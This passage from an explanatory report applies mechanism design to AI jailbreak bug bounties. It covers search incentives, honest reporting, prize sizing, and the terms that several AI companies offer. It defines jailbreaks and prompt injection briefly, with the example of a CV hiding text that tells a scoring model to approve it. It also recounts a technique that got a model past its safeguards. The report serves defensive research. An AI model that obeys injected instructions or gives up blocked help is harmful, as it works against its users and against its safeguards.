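# Bug bounties and disclosure rules for AI jailbreaks: what mechanism design predicts about participation and honest reporting

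## What is a jailbreak bounty, and why is it a problem of incentives?

A jailbreak bounty is a reward that an AI company pays to an outside researcher for reporting a way around the safeguards on one of its models. The idea comes from software security, where companies pay independent researchers to report flaws in their code, usually through programs called bug bounties. AI developers have reason to want the same help. In June 2026, Anthropic issued its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, about one of its most capable models. The company wrote that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that someone will likely find a jailbreak of the most serious kind eventually. What happens then depends largely on who that person is and what they stand to gain by telling the company. Economists have studied incentive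 problems like this for more than half a century in a field called mechanism design, and some have modeled bug bounties in particular.

### Jailbreaks and their neighbours

A jailbreak is an input or method that makes an AI model give help its safeguards should block. Anthropic lists several layers of safeguards on Fable 5: training that teaches the model to decline dangerous requests, controls on who has access, monitoring after the fact, and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look harmful.

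Suppose a bookshop runs a chatbot that must never give away the ending of a detective novel. A customer who finds an odd way of asking that gets the chatbot to name the murderer in one book has found a jailbreak. If the same way of asking works for every detective novel in the shop, it is a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a whole set of forbidden questions.

Real cases fall between these poles. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a margin of safety. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests within that margin, a narrow harmful one obtains one specific kind of dangerous help, and a universal one obtains a whole class of it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about a UK government team's attacks on leading models, Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe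 that repeatedly yields accurate, harmful information, and contrasts it with a single toxic remark.

A company that pays for universal jailbreaks needs a test for them. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (2024) required a jailbreak to get the model to answer a fixed number of specific harmful questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt to get answers to all five of the company's biosafety questions, starting from a fresh chat and without triggering moderation. A jailbreak therefore counts as universal if it works on a list of questions that the company wrote.

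Prompt injection, which people often confuse with jailbreaking, is an attack in which a third party hides instructions in material that a model will read on someone else's behalf. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. One applicant hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. The victim is the recruiter, who is the user, whereas in a jailbreak the user gets round the rules. Bounty programmes treat the two attacks differently. OpenAI (2026), for example, accepts prompt injections in its public safety programme but leaves jailbreaks to separate, private ones.

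A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone make it do something its makers never intended. The classic example, which David C uses for comparison, is SQL injection. A web page might ask visitors for a surname. If the program inserts what they type directly into a database query, the database can run part of it as a command, which lets a visitor see or change other people's records. Programmers know how to prevent this. They write the query so that the database never treats the visitor's text as a command.

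### The life of a report

A bounty programme is a standing or time-limited offer with published terms that specify which models and harms are in scope, what counts as success, how much the company will pay and what the researcher may say about it afterwards. Most software companies run their programmes through a platform such as HackerOne, which takes in reports, helps to check them, settles disputes and handles payment. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, point out that this splits control between the company, which chooses the scope and the payments, and the platform, which sets the rules that determine who can enter and which reports get through. Private programmes admit only invited or vetted researchers. Applicants to OpenAI's (2026) biology programme, for example, give their name, affiliation and experience, and those it accepts sign a non-disclosure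 agreement before they start.

After that, the process resembles the one for ordinary software flaws. CERT/CC, which has coordinated the handling of software vulnerabilities since 1988, lists the first steps as discovery, reporting, validation and triage, and remediation. The person who discovers the flaw is called the finder. In triage, someone reproduces the jailbreak, confirms that it is in scope, checks that nobody reported it earlier, and judges how severe it is. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that aid cyberattacks. The scale covers how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it.

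The company then decides whether to pay and works on a fix. In one episode from June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier after Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

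Under coordinated disclosure, the finder is supposed to report privately to the maker and publish only after the maker has had time to fix the problem. The Amazon report instead came to the attention of the US government, which imposed export controls on June 12, three days after the model's release, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all users until July 1. Anthropic maintained throughout that weaker models could do everything the report had shown.

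### A company that cannot see what it is paying for

A company that wants someone to find and report a jailbreak in its model does not know how much time and effort the search would take any given researcher, and it cannot watch them work. When a report arrives, the company cannot tell whether the researcher has withheld anything.

Mechanism design is the study of how to write rules for people in this position. Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the field, defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a rule, fixed beforehand, assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey for the Nobel Prize he shared, gives this definition. A bounty programme fits it well, since reports are the messages, staying silent also counts as a message, and the published terms are the rule.

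Private information is what one party knows and the other does not. The standard example is the researcher's cost of searching. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) includes in this cost the time spent understanding the system, the work of building a test set-up, and whatever the researcher could have earned or enjoyed doing something else. It also allows a negative cost for people who would search for pleasure. A finder's knowledge of how far a jailbreak extends is also private information.

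Hidden effort is work that the company cannot observe. In tests that are now several model generations old, Davies's team needed about ten minutes to break one model and over seven hours to break another released six months later. The company cannot tell a researcher who gives up after ten minutes from one who gives up after seven hours, because neither sends it anything. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) uses economists' older names for the two difficulties, adverse selection for getting people to share what they know and moral hazard for getting them to do work that nobody can monitor.

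The participation constraint requires that taking part pay a researcher at least as well as staying out. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models the payoff from searching as *pV* − *c*, where *V* is the prize, *p* is the researcher's chance of winning it and *c* is the private cost of searching. Staying out pays zero, so a researcher joins only if *pV* is at least *c*.

A researcher's chance of being paid, *p*, depends on what the other researchers do. In an invented example, a company offers a $10,000 prize, and two researchers might search for the same jailbreak. Each one who searches has a one-half probability of finding it, and if both find it, the company pays one of them at random. Searching costs each researcher either $2,000 or $4,500, with equal probability, and each knows only their own cost.

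A researcher without a rival has a 1/2 chance of winning $10,000, so the expected reward is $5,000, and the researcher would search whether the cost is $2,000 or $4,500. If a rival is certain to search, the chance of winning drops to 3/8, because the rival also succeeds in half of the cases where the researcher does, and the winner is then drawn by lot. The expected reward falls to $3,750, which covers a cost of $2,000 but not $4,500.

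Neither researcher knows which of these situations they are in, so each acts on a belief about the other. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each researcher, that say what to do at each possible cost. No researcher can do better by changing only their own plan, given what they believe about the others' costs and plans. Here, the equilibrium is for each researcher to search if their cost is $2,000 and stay out if it is $4,500. Each then faces a rival who searches half the time, so the expected reward from searching is the average of $5,000 and $3,750, or $4,375. A low-cost researcher gains $2,375 on average by searching, while a high-cost one would lose $125. The company has a 44% chance that someone finds the jailbreak, since each researcher searches half the time and succeeds in half of those searches (1 − (3/4)² = 7/16).

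The company wants honest reports as well as participation. Rules are incentive compatible if each participant does at least as well by being honest as by doing anything else. Rules that look fair often fail this test. In Myerson's example, a seller privately values an object at $0 or $80 and a buyer values it at $20 or $100, with all combinations equally likely. A mediator asks each for their value and, if the buyer's figure is higher, sets the price halfway between the two. A seller who values the object at $0 can expect to gain $30 by admitting it and $45 by claiming that it is worth $80.

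Myerson fixes this by making the false claim less profitable. The best price available to a seller who claims $80 falls from $90 to $80, and that sale goes through only five times in six. The honest seller also gets a somewhat better price from a reluctant buyer. Lying and honesty now both earn the seller $33.33 on average, but one time in twelve, a sale that would have benefited both sides does not take place. Private information generally causes losses of this kind, and Hurwicz proved an early version of this result in 1972.

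A bounty programme can have the same problem. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company pays $10,000 for a universal jailbreak and $3,000 for each narrow one. A finder whose single method gets answers to five forbidden questions could disguise it as five narrow jailbreaks and collect $15,000. The company would pay $5,000 more and would not see the method behind all five.

The revelation principle states that an incentive-compatible mechanism, in which people tell the truth, can reproduce any equilibrium of any other mechanism. An economist who wants to know the best that a bounty programme could achieve therefore needs to search only among incentive-compatible mechanisms. If none of them can reach a goal, then no other bounty programme can reach it either.

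### Searching, reporting, and telling the whole truth

For a jailbreak to reach the company in usable form, somebody has to make three decisions in its favour.

Researchers must decide to search. The participation constraint and hidden effort matter most in this decision, and it is where the economic models are strongest. *Crowdsearch* covers only this choice. A researcher who finds the object collects the prize if they win it, and the model has no option to withhold the discovery.

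Someone who finds a jailbreak must then decide whether to report it. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, describes disclosure as a process in which the finder repeatedly asks what to do with the discovery and whom else to inform. The company is only one option. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) observes that many jailbreakers post their findings on X instead, and repeats a warning from Anthropic that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious finder may sell them. The model that Oyama and colleagues build on, by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, includes people who exploit flaws, but it sorts everyone into researchers or attackers before the game begins, so it doesn't cover someone who finds a flaw and then decides whether to report or exploit it.

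Finders must also choose to report everything truthfully, which is the problem of incentive compatibility. They can instead split one discovery into several reports, hold back a stronger variant for a later round, or exaggerate the harm.

The decisions come in sequence, but a sensible researcher reasons backward from the last one. Someone who expects the company to grade reports harshly will value the prize less and may never start looking. That expectation is plausible because the company also has private information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade jailbreaks by rubrics that outsiders cannot see, and that developers can protect their reputations by grading low.

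### Where jailbreaks may part from software

Economists built these models for bugs in code, and there are two places where jailbreaks might not fit them.

Bounty models can account for researchers who want more than money. Gal-Or and colleagues add a reputation gain to the bounty, and a negative cost can represent enjoyment. But people who break AI models may have other motives, such as the freedom to publish or public safety, and a reward that requires silence could then repel the people it should attract.

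Jailbreaks also differ from software vulnerabilities in how they are fixed. Anthropic remarks in a footnote to *Redeploying Fable 5* that software vulnerabilities are generally "more straightforwardly discovered and patched" than jailbreaks, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave hold that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. In *Crowdsearch*, a find is worth a fixed amount, *W*, to whoever offers the prize. The value of a jailbreak report depends on how many related jailbreaks the fix also stops, and the company and the finder may not know that number when the report comes in.

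## What do AI companies pay for today, and on what terms?

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for jailbreaks, while Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI pay only for other kinds of flaws in their products. OpenAI and Anthropic limit payment to universal jailbreaks on dangerous subjects, mainly biology, and to vetted researchers who sign a non-disclosure agreement.

### Anthropic's offers

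On August 8, 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in high-risk areas, such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The offer covered safeguards that the company had not yet released, so researchers needed an invitation to test them and had about a week to apply. Anthropic was already running an invite-only programme for safety flaws in its released models, so Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) was slightly too strong in reporting that no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers.

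According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, the company gave entrants a list of ten forbidden queries and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. In February 2025 the company held an open challenge with eight levels. It offered $10,000 to the first person to pass them all and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak, and paid four teams a total of $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

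The top reward rose to $25,000 in May 2025. That round, described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), covered only CBRN weapons and closed on May 18. Four days later the company moved the participants to a new programme on Claude Opus 4 and kept accepting applications. By then Anthropic had also made a bounty part of its formal safety commitments, listing one among the measures it takes to meet ASL-3, the standard of protection it sets for models that might help someone make such weapons.

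The current biology programme is still private. It pays up to $35,000 for new techniques that get answers to a fixed set of harmful biology questions, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In July 2026, Anthropic added a separate channel on HackerOne for jailbreaks that make Fable 5 help with cyberattacks. It invited security researchers to submit them for review but announced no reward.

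### OpenAI's three programmes

OpenAI at first refused to pay for jailbreaks. When it opened a bug bounty in 2023, with security rewards of up to $20,000, it asked researchers to report model safety issues through a separate form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's explanation that such issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed."

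OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) set a pass-or-fail test for one kind of safety issue. Researchers had to get ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user, to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry. The first researcher to do so with a single prompt would receive $25,000, and the first team to do so with several prompts would receive $10,000. OpenAI might make smaller awards for partial success. Applicants submitted a short summary of their track record and a 150-word plan.

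OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the same prizes, took applications for three weeks and added the condition that the prompt not trigger moderation. For GPT-5.5, in April 2026, OpenAI cut the number of questions to five and limited the test to Codex Desktop. It kept the $25,000 prize for the first success but dropped the $10,000 one.

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI made the biology bounty a standing programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. The programme now accepts applications at any time and covers OpenAI's frontier models from GPT-5.6 onward. In the announcement, OpenAI does not repeat the earlier wording that reserved the reward for the first success, but it doesn't promise to pay later finders either.

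OpenAI also launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. It accepts reports of agents taking harmful actions, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions. To qualify, an attack that uses text to hijack someone else's agent must work at least half the time. The program excludes jailbreaks, even serious ones. OpenAI's own examples of excluded jailbreaks are minor, such as a model using rude language or repeating what anyone could find with a search engine. Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, gives the top reward as $7,500.

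The third programme covers ordinary security flaws. OpenAI raised the programme's rewards in November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports base rewards of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones. Bonuses for well-written reports and for loyalty can bring the total to $172,000.

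### Four companies that leave jailbreaks out

In October 2025 Google started a reward programme for flaws in its AI products. Qualifying flaws include attacks that make an AI product act against its user, leak sensitive data or help with phishing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The top base reward is $20,000, and multipliers can raise it to $30,000. Google does not pay for getting a model to produce forbidden content. Keverenge (2026) writes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google's programme for open-source software has stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities because automated submissions rose sharply.

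Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays between $250 and $30,000, depending on the type of flaw, its severity and the quality of the report. A critical flaw that lets an attacker run code earns $30,000 with a high-quality report and $10,000 with a poor one. Microsoft accepts reports of harmful content but does not normally pay for them, and it excludes prompt injections that affect only the attacker's own security. That exclusion usually covers jailbreaks, because the user is the one breaking the safeguards. Reports of flaws in the OpenAI models inside Copilot go to OpenAI. Microsoft also ran a month-long bounty on Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2026 for participants in one hacking event.

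xAI, in rules that ran until June 2026, asked researchers to email jailbreaks to its safety team and offered up to $20,000 for security flaws. It reserved the right to pay nothing for any report. A low grade has the same effect. In December 2024, Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, quoted a researcher who had spent weeks answering xAI's questions about prompt injection flaws, only for the company to close every report as "Informational". In xAI's later price list, that grade carries no payment.

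The best evidence on Meta is a July 2025 comparison of seven AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. It found that Meta limited its bounties to privacy and security issues, such as extracting a model's training data. Anthropic was then the only one of the seven with a bounty on universal jailbreaks.

### What a jailbreak is worth beside a security flaw

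The table compares the current programmes. A dash marks a term with no published figure or rule.

| Company and programme | Scope | Who may enter | Top reward | Payment rule | Secrecy terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 onward | Vetted applicants | $50,000 | Must defeat a set biosafety challenge; part-awards at OpenAI's discretion | Non-disclosure agreement |
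| OpenAI, safety | Agent hijacks, information leaks, account abuse; no jailbreaks | Public | $7,500 | Agent hijacks must work at least half the time | – |
| OpenAI, security | Software flaws | Public | $100,000; $172,000 with bonuses | By severity, report quality and loyalty | Responsible disclosure |
| Anthropic, biology | New universal jailbreaks | Invited or vetted applicants | $35,000 | Must answer a set list of questions | Non-disclosure agreement |
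| Anthropic, cyber | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Security researchers | None announced | – | – |
| Anthropic, security | Flaws in code and infrastructure; no jailbreaks | Public | – | First reproducible report | No disclosure before written confirmation |
| Google, AI products | Security and abuse flaws; no jailbreaks | Public | $20,000; $30,000 with multipliers | By product and type of flaw | – |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Security flaws; no content issues | Public | $30,000 | By type, severity and report quality | Coordinated disclosure |
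| Meta | Privacy and security flaws (July 2025) | Public | – | – | – |
| xAI | Security flaws; jailbreaks by email | Public | $20,000 | Earliest valid report, by severity | Responsible disclosure |

Before bonuses, OpenAI pays more for a universal biology jailbreak than for an ordinary critical security flaw, but half as much as for an exceptional one. Google pays nothing for a jailbreak, while Arghire (2026), in *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*, reports a new $250,000 reward for flaws that give an attacker full administrative control in Google's cloud. Microsoft pays at most $8,000 for inference manipulation, its term for interfering with how a model answers particular requests, compared with $30,000 for the worst conventional flaws.

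Top rewards are only a rough guide to what a researcher can expect to earn, because the chance of winning varies between programmes. To use invented figures, a 5% chance at $50,000 is worth $2,500 on average, while a 20% chance at $30,000 is worth $6,000. Security programmes also pay for lesser discoveries. A researcher who looks for a critical flaw in ChatGPT and finds a medium one still earns something, but one who clears four of five biology questions is paid only if OpenAI chooses to.

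According to Pogorelec, when OpenAI changed its security rewards in November, it also applied the new rates to reports still awaiting a decision and topped up bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days. Finders who expect rewards to rise have a reason to delay reporting, and back-payment weakens that incentive.

People who cannot get into a private programme can sell their findings to 0DIN instead. Its *Program Scope* lists rewards of $500 to $15,000 for flaws, including jailbreaks, in AI models and applications from a range of companies.

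### The terms as a mechanism

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty offered $25,000 only to the first researcher to clear every question. Anthropic's 2024 bounty was for novel attacks, so a second researcher could also qualify by using a different method.

In the earlier invented example, two researchers competed for a single $10,000 prize, anyone with a high search cost stayed out, and the company had a 44% chance of receiving a report. If the two would instead find different jailbreaks and the company pays $10,000 for each, a rival no longer reduces anyone's expected reward, which stays at $5,000. That covers even the higher search cost of $4,500, so both search. The chance of at least one report rises to 75%, and the company's expected payout rises from $4,375 to $10,000.

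OpenAI decides whether to give smaller awards for partial success after it has seen the work, not by a rule set in advance. In another example with invented figures, a researcher expects a 5% chance of clearing all the questions and a 25% chance of clearing some of them. The $50,000 reward is worth $2,500 to them on average, and a guaranteed $5,000 for partial success would add $1,250. If searching costs $3,000, the researcher takes part when OpenAI posts the smaller reward in advance, but not when they expect nothing for partial success. The $10,000 prize of 2025 partly provided this kind of incentive.

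Restricted entry has mixed effects on participation. Each entrant faces fewer rivals and so has a better chance of winning, and the company can turn away people who seem likely to misuse what they find. Anthropic said a small group also allows it to give timely feedback. But companies can't observe skill directly, and a track record is an imperfect sign of it, so a talented newcomer may have nothing to show on an application. Late entrants are also at a disadvantage. Someone OpenAI accepted at the June 22 deadline for GPT-5.5 had five weeks to test the model, and competed with people who might have started in April.

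Researchers who join a bounty that bans publication give up the chance to test a released model independently and publish the results, which they could otherwise do if they were willing to risk losing their account. Searching takes the same effort either way, so joining is the better choice only if the expected reward exceeds the expected value of publishing. With a 5% chance of success, a $50,000 reward attracts only people who expect publishing to be worth less than $2,500 to them. When the reward was $25,000, the cut-off was $1,250. OpenAI's agreement for GPT-5.5 covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, so entrants gave up publication even if they won nothing. Researchers can't independently test safeguards that a company has yet to release, so secrecy may be less of a deterrent in Anthropic's early-access rounds.

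People who find ordinary software flaws get better terms than people who find jailbreaks. In its security policy of May 2026, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to agree on the timing and wait for written confirmation. It also offers safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who follow the policy in good faith, report unconditionally and make no threats. The policy does not cover jailbreaks, but it gives an email address for reporting them.

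Under the same policy, Anthropic pays only one bounty for several flaws that share an underlying cause. If applied to jailbreaks, this rule would remove the profit from reporting one universal jailbreak as five narrow ones, but only if the company can tell that the five share a cause.

### Criticism of scope and timing

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticises these programmes as too narrow. When the post appeared, OpenAI's biology bounty covered one model in one application, admitted only approved researchers and lasted about three months. Anthropic's May 2025 round had lasted about a week. Short rounds favour people who can drop other work at once, and anyone who finds a jailbreak after the round closes gets no reward. OpenAI met much of this objection by making its programme permanent in July 2026, though it kept the vetting and the secrecy.

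The author also wants companies to pay for any jailbreak that gives substantial help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI says it excludes forbidden content from its public programme because such cases are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". Companies sometimes reason the same way about ordinary software. Microsoft does not usually pay for a pattern of flaws when it is already working on a broad fix. Anthropic has warned that it will probably close some reports about Claude Code, its programming tool, as duplicates while it reworks the feature they concern. But a narrow jailbreak that gives real help with a weapon is dangerous however hard it is to fix.

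Another complaint is that OpenAI requires an agent hijack to work at least half the time, which the author calls far too high. The complaint is reasonable for hijacks, since an attack that works one time in ten would hijack about 100 agents if sent to 1,000 people's agents. The rule does make reports easier to check. Five attempts have a 97% chance of reproducing an attack that works half the time, while an attack that works 5% of the time needs about 45 attempts for a 90% chance. OpenAI's detailed rules are less strict than its announcement, since they allow less reliable attacks with serious effects if the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke.

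The post also reports that OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded only six flaws, and that the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. Its author thinks this is most likely because OpenAI's systems are mostly robust, but notes that outsiders cannot check, because the company does not publish which reports it accepts or rejects, or why. The author suggests that companies publish examples of both, which would help researchers estimate their chance of being paid before deciding whether a search is worth doing.

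## How large must a reward be before researchers start to search?

In a simple model by Gersbach and colleagues, nobody searches unless the reward exceeds the lowest search cost of any researcher divided by the probability that a search succeeds. If that cost is $12,500 and a search succeeds half the time, the reward must be more than $25,000. Above that level, the number of people who search depends on what each of them expects the others to do.

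### The entry threshold

A company invites *n* people to look for one hidden flaw, and each decides whether to search. Searching costs a person *c*, which only that person knows. Everyone knows the distribution of costs, where *F*(*c*) is the probability that a person's cost is *c* or less. Each person who searches finds the flaw with probability *q*, independently of the others. If several people find it, the company gives the prize *V* to one of them at random.

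The expected reward is the same for everyone, so if it justifies a search that costs $15,000, it also justifies one that costs $10,000. Each person can therefore decide whether to search using a single number, the entry threshold, which is the highest cost at which they would search. Gersbach and colleagues give conditions under which everybody uses the same threshold, *c*\*.

Each invited person then searches with probability *F*(*c*\*) and finds the flaw with probability *qF*(*c*\*). All *n* of them come away with nothing with probability (1 − *qF*(*c*\*))ⁿ, so the chance that somebody finds the flaw is

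*P* = 1 − (1 − *qF*(*c*\*))ⁿ.

The company pays *V* whenever somebody finds the flaw, so its expected payout is *V* × *P*. On average *nF*(*c*\*) people search, and all of them have the same chance of winning. Someone whose cost is exactly *c*\* must just break even, because otherwise people with slightly higher costs would search too. This gives

*c*\* = *V* · [1 − (1 − *qF*(*c*\*))ⁿ] / (*nF*(*c*\*)).

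The threshold is the company's expected payout divided by the expected number of searchers. In the earlier example of two researchers and a $10,000 prize, the company expected to pay $4,375 and one person searched on average, so a search was worth $4,375.

A higher threshold means more rivals, which lowers the right-hand side of the equation, so only one value of *c*\* satisfies it. The right-hand side can never exceed *qV*, the expected winnings of a searcher with no rivals. If *qV* is no higher than the lowest search cost among researchers, nobody gains by searching.

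### What $25,000 and $50,000 buy

To see what OpenAI's reward increase from $25,000 to $50,000 might do, suppose that search costs are spread evenly between $12,500 and $62,500 and that half of all searches succeed. These costs and the success rate are invented.

With a $25,000 reward, a researcher with no rivals expects to win $12,500, which only just covers the lowest possible cost of searching, so nobody gains by entering, however many people the company invites. With a $50,000 reward and ten people invited, a researcher searches only if their cost is below about $18,900. Only 13% of people have costs that low, so 1.3 people search on average, and the chance that someone finds the flaw is 0.48.

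| Prize | Threshold, ten invited | Average number who search | Chance of a find, ten invited | Chance of a find, unlimited crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | – | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| $35,000 | $15,400 | 0.6 | 25% | 51% |
| $50,000 | $18,900 | 1.3 | 48% | 80% |
| $100,000 | $27,100 | 2.9 | 79% | 98% |

With a $50,000 reward, even an unlimited number of researchers would find the flaw only 80% of the time. As the company invites more people, competition lowers the threshold towards the lowest cost, $12,500. The company's expected payout approaches $39,800, which covers the costs of about 3.2 searchers at $12,500 each. If more searched, they would lose money on average. With an average of 3.2 searchers, each with an even chance of success, nobody finds the flaw about one time in five.

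Of all the search costs in a very large crowd, only the lowest affects the chance of success. Two such crowds with the same lowest cost have the same chance, even if most people in one have far higher costs than most people in the other.

In this example, a $50,000 prize open to everyone achieves about as much as a $100,000 prize open to ten people, at half the expected payout. But the model leaves out the work of reading a crowd's reports and the danger of letting in people who would misuse what they find.

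### When more people find less

Inviting more people adds potential searchers, but it also lowers each person's chance of winning, which lowers the threshold. The first effect is always stronger in the example above, but Gersbach and colleagues give other examples in which it is not.

In one of these, restated here in dollars, the prize is $50,000, anyone who searches is certain to find the flaw, and nearly nine people in ten have costs between $45,000 and $50,000. With two people invited, the threshold is about $45,800 and each person searches with probability 17%. With four invited, the threshold falls only to about $44,100, but so many people have costs in that narrow range that the probability of each person searching drops to 8%. The chance that someone finds the flaw therefore falls slightly, from 31.1% to 29.2%, and starts to recover when the company invites a fifth person.

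The same thing can happen when the prize is very generous. If costs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and the prize is almost twice that maximum, two invited people are nearly certain to search and find the flaw 99.99% of the time, while four people find it 99.2% of the time.

Both examples assume a flaw that anyone can find by looking. Gersbach and colleagues prove that if the flaw is hard enough to find, inviting more people always helps. Their condition holds when a search succeeds less than about 72% of the time if costs are spread evenly from zero, or less than about 9% of the time if costs are bunched as in the first example. Universal jailbreaks of well-defended models are hard to find, so a company offering a bounty for them probably has little to fear from inviting too many people and should worry more about offering too little money. If a search has a 1% chance of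 success, a $50,000 prize is worth at most $500 to the searcher.

### Adding an expert

A company might also pay an expert to search alongside outside researchers. The expert always searches, however much effort it takes, and in the main version of the model competes for the prize on the same terms as everyone else. Outsiders know this, so fewer of them search.

Adding a weak expert can therefore lower the chance that anyone finds the flaw. Together, the two outsiders with bunched costs find it 31.1% of the time. If the company adds an expert with an 11% chance of finding it, success falls to 29.2%, the same as if it had invited a third outsider. By the same equations, the expert needs a chance of about 24% to bring success back to 31.1%, well above the 17% chance each outsider had before the expert joined.

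Paying experts can make a programme more efficient even though it shrinks the crowd, according to a summary of an earlier version of the model, *Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes*. In tests that Anthropic published in January 2026, participants in its bounty failed to find a universal jailbreak for one version of its safeguards. Expert testers outside the bounty found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), an example of how a developer might argue that its model is safe to release, assumes that the developer uses both contractors and a public bounty.

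### One prize or several

If several people find the same flaw, the company could divide the money among them instead of giving it all to one. Gersbach and colleagues show that for a fixed total, a single prize attracts the most searchers and gives the best chance of finding the flaw. Dividing the total into equal prizes, one for each invited person, attracts the fewest. A second prize pays out only if at least two people find the flaw, so money set aside for it doesn't reward a sole finder.

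However, a company can sometimes gain more on average by accepting a lower chance of success. Suppose two people have search costs spread evenly between zero and $50,000, both are certain to find the flaw if they search, and a find is worth $100,000 to the company. These figures rescale an example in the paper. A single $50,000 prize gives an 89% chance of success and an average gain of $44,400. Splitting it into a first prize of $37,500 and a second of $12,500 lowers the chance of success to 84% but raises the average gain to $48,000.

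Splitting the prize helps only because $50,000 was more than the company should have offered. A single prize of about $42,900 gives the same 84% and the same $48,000. So a company that can choose the size of the prize does not need to split it, at least in this model.

The result does not apply to a company that pays separately for each different jailbreak.

### People who would search for nothing

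The results for large crowds are very different if some people enjoy the work enough to have no search cost. When costs run from $12,500 to $62,500, a $50,000 prize succeeds 48% of the time with ten people invited and 74% with a hundred. When costs run from zero to $50,000, the same prize succeeds 78% of the time with ten people and 99.4% with a hundred. As this second crowd grows further, the chance of success approaches 100% and the best prize for the company falls towards zero.

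*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* treats a positive lowest cost as more realistic for public programmes, because even very able people have to do the search and explain what they found. Jailbreakers who post their discoveries on X without payment are evidence against this, though some of them might want money to do the same work under a non-disclosure agreement. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) uses data from Google's programmes to study how strongly researchers respond to money in practice.

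### The best prize for a large crowd

So far the prize has been given. A company that values a find at *W* can work out how much to offer. In a very large crowd the people who search have costs close to the lowest one, *c*₀, and just break even. The company's expected payout is therefore the average number of searchers, *k*, times *c*₀. The chance that all of them fail is e^(−*qk*), so the company's average gain is

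*W*(1 − e^(−*qk*)) − *kc*₀.

Attracting slightly more search is worth the money as long as *Wq*e^(−*qk*) is greater than *c*₀. At the best prize the two are equal, which means that the company accepts a chance of failure of *c*₀/(*Wq*). Solving for the number of searchers, and then for the prize that attracts them, gives the formula that Gersbach and colleagues derive:

*V* = *W* · *c*₀ · ln(*Wq*/*c*₀) / (*Wq* − *c*₀).

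With the same invented costs as before, and a find worth $1 million to the company, the best prize is about $94,600. It attracts 7.4 searchers on average and produces a find 97.5% of the time. A $50,000 prize would save the company about $52,000 in expected payouts, but it would also lower the chance of a find by 18 percentage points, an expected loss of about $178,000.

The best prize rises slowly with the value of a find. Raising that value from $1 million to $10 million would increase the best prize only to about $150,000. Halving the chance that a search succeeds, from 1/2 to 1/4, has a slightly larger effect, raising the prize to about $158,000. If the lowest cost were $1,250, the best prize would drop to about $15,000. A company setting a reward should therefore spend less time estimating what a jailbreak report is worth to it and more time estimating how hard and costly jailbreaks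 are to find.

The formula applies only to large crowds. With a small invited group, the best prize can rise or fall when one more person is invited or the flaw becomes easier to find.

### Choosing who may enter

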